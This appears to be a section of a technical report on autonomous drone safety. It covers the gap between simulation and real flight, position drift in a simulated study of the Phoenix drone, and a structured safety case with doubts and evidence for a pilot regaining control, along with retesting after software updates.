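Software that navigates from camera images and written instructions depends heavily on conditions that simulators only approximate. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of such systems, divides the gap between simulation and real flight into three parts. The first is visual, because real images contain motion blur, glare and reflections that simulated ones often lack. The second is motion. A command such as "forward 2 metres" may work perfectly in simulation, while a real drone has to cope with wind and slow motors. The third is the complexity of real surroundings, which can include moving people and unexpected obstructions.

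Learned software can perform much worse in unfamiliar places even in simulation, with no real camera, wind or motor involved. Chen and colleagues cite results from OpenFly, a navigation benchmark, where success fell by about two-thirds, from 33.2% in scenes seen during training to 10.7% in unseen ones. Newer models may do better, but a team should test them in unfamiliar simulated places before relying on a result from familiar ones.

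Two other figures in the review do not measure the gap between simulation and reality. The fall in success from 46.8% to 22.5% is the difference between navigating with a map made beforehand and navigating without one, although the review presents it as a loss between simulation and reality. The success rates of 5.1% for AI and 80.8% for human pilots come from a 2023 benchmark that runs in a simulator, so they show only how weak early models were in simulation.

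Developers can reduce the visual gap by building simulated scenes from images of real places with a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting, or by varying the textures, lighting and physics during training so that the software learns not to depend on them. Chen and colleagues describe systems that moved directly from such scenes to real drones. They also caution that a scene can look real and still lack information about what its objects are and how they behave when touched.

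How much this matters for an authority limit depends on what triggers the limit. If a drone must request permission before flying over a school, but its vision model misclassifies the school as an office block, it won't request permission. A simulated test of that limit therefore needs realistic images. A limit defined by map coordinates depends on the drone's estimate of its own position, not on the camera.

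### The Phoenix study and its stated limits

*Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (Amiri, November 2026) shows in simulation how far a drone's position estimate can drift without satellite positioning. The study tested guidance software for the Phoenix, a small drone that takes off vertically from its tail. ArduPilot flew the simulated drone along a route of about 2.4 kilometres near Boulder, Colorado, navigating by motion sensors, a compass, air pressure and airspeed. The drone had to land within 25 metres of its destination.

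In three flights over the full route, the drone landed 21.6, 7.3 and 31.6 metres from its destination, so the third flight failed. That flight still ended with a normal landing and motor shutdown, and all 4,455 internal data packets passed their 14 consistency checks. By the drone's own estimate, it was 6.4 metres from the destination. In 95% of comparisons, the software's predictions were within 1.3 centimetres of its own later estimates, but the corresponding figure for the true position error was 26.9 metres, about 2,000 times as large.

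Amiri compared the drone's own position estimate with the simulator's true position, which the navigation software never received. A tester who used the drone's estimate would have passed the flight, but the estimate was wrong by 29.7 metres at the end. A geofence that relied on it could have been nearly 30 metres out of place, and Amiri warns that drift makes geofences less valid.

The study also states that its tests disabled satellite positioning in the settings and did not include jamming or false signals. A jammed receiver may report bad positions before it stops reporting any, and false signals can produce wrong positions that look normal. The tests therefore provide evidence of how far the drone drifts once its software has stopped using satellites, but not of whether the software would stop using them in time.

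Amiri also did not test failures of sensors, motors or communications, and the system's failsafes exist only in the design. Over the third flight, the simulated battery monitor recorded six times as much energy use as the guidance software's model. The monitor's reading fell to zero during the flight while the guidance software still treated the battery as full. The completed landing is therefore weak evidence that a real Phoenix could finish the route. Amiri calls for tests with physical hardware, on the ground and in supervised flight, but none has taken place.

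### A short safety case for regaining control

Regulators and engineers combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces* (Hunter, Gohar and colleagues, 2025) arranges its safety case as a tree, with the main goal at the top, smaller goals supporting it, and evidence at the bottom. Notes on context state where the argument applies.

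Hunter and colleagues counted 288,202 combinations of pilots, drones, missions and weather conditions from a partial list. Writing a new safety case for every flight would be impractical, so they wrote general safety cases with blanks to fill in for each flight. If any evidence in a safety case becomes false, for instance because the gusts now exceed the drone's limit, the pilot should reconsider the flight or reduce the risk in another way.

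A short safety case for the override could have this goal: "The pilot can regain control within two seconds of moving the mode switch." It would list the drone model, software versions and settings as context. The case would apply to a drone flying in Offboard mode within 500 metres of the pilot, in winds below 10 m/s, with manual control enabled and a valid position estimate. Four claims would support the goal.

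| Supporting claim | Time allowed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The command reaches the autopilot | 0.4 seconds | Radio delays measured in flight at up to 500 metres |
| The autopilot enters Position mode and stays there | 0.6 seconds | Simulated overrides in every mission state, repeated on the physical flight controller and, for a sample, in flight |
| The drone starts to follow the sticks | 1.0 second | Flight traces that compare stick movements with the drone's acceleration |
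| The drone in service matches the one tested | None | A comparison of versions and settings before each takeoff, and regular inspections |

Simulation supplies most of the evidence for only one of the four claims. Each claim also has to be more reliable than all four combined, as with the five conditions for a successful intervention.

### Doubts that could defeat it

Gohar and colleagues call a doubt that would weaken or invalidate a safety case a defeater, and phrase each one as an "unless". They sorted defeaters from ten papers, including their own work on drones, into seven groups: faulty logic, problems in the operating context, weak evidence, bad requirements, design weaknesses, deliberate attacks and uncertainty. Ten papers are a small sample, so the list is more useful for prompting questions than for proving that a team has considered everything. Applying the list to the override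 raises these doubts.

| The pilot can regain control within two seconds, unless… | What would answer the doubt |
|---|---|
| interference weakens the radio link near the edge of its range | Field flights at 500 metres, in places with heavy radio traffic |
| turbulence, which the tests left out, throws the drone about | Field flights in gusty wind |
| the mission software takes control back | Simulation in every mission state, a sample of field flights, and retesting after each update |
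| a new version or setting changes what the switch does | Retesting after each update, and the check before takeoff |
| pilots mostly take over at moments that the tests rarely covered | Logs from service |
| pilots push the switch one position too far | Logs from service, and unannounced faults in training |
| one electrical fault disables the transmitter and the ground station together | A design review and a test on the ground |
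| somebody jams the link | Tests at an approved site, or a narrower claim with a separately tested failsafe |

Field flights are essential for resolving doubts about radio and turbulence, because a more thorough search in the same simulator would repeat the same simplifications. Logs from service show what pilots and drones do when nobody has planned a test. Khatiri and colleagues report that PX4's logs include sensor readings, commands received during the flight and motor signals. The operator also has to record the switch at the transmitter to count commands that never reached the drone.

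Service logs can also fail to show near misses. Khatiri and colleagues tested whether erratic steering commands warn of danger near obstacles. In their simulations, 11% to 36% of unsafe situations, depending on the dataset, had no clear warning of this kind. An operator who reviews only flights that look erratic would miss these cases, so the review should also include a random sample of flights that look normal.

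If a doubt turns out to be justified, the team can repair the drone or narrow the claim. Suppose tests show that the drone ignores Position mode during the first four seconds of takeoff. The team could limit the claim to the part of the flight after takeoff. That would make the safety case correct but would not reduce the risk to people nearby, so the team would also need another safety measure for those four seconds, such as keeping people away from the launch point.

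### After an update

Current rules effectively require a new certification for every change to an AI model, which Butler and colleagues call an impossible bottleneck for software that keeps learning. They propose continuous certification instead, based on in-flight monitoring, periodic audits and formal checks of the update process. Regulators could widen or narrow the permitted uses as evidence from operations accumulates.

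That suits behaviour that occurs on every flight, such as following a route. It works less well for overrides, which are rare. If a fleet's pilots override a drone once every 50 flight hours, collecting the 299 successful overrides needed to support a 99% success rate would take almost 15,000 flight hours, and the developer would probably have released another update by then.

Most retesting therefore has to happen in simulation, and the team can decide how much flying to add based on what the update changed. After a change to the map display, rerunning the simulated overrides may be enough. After a change to message timing, sensor drivers or mode logic, the team should also repeat the tests on the physical flight controller and fly some of the paired tests again. The team measured the error ε on the old software, and the new version may differ more from its simulation.
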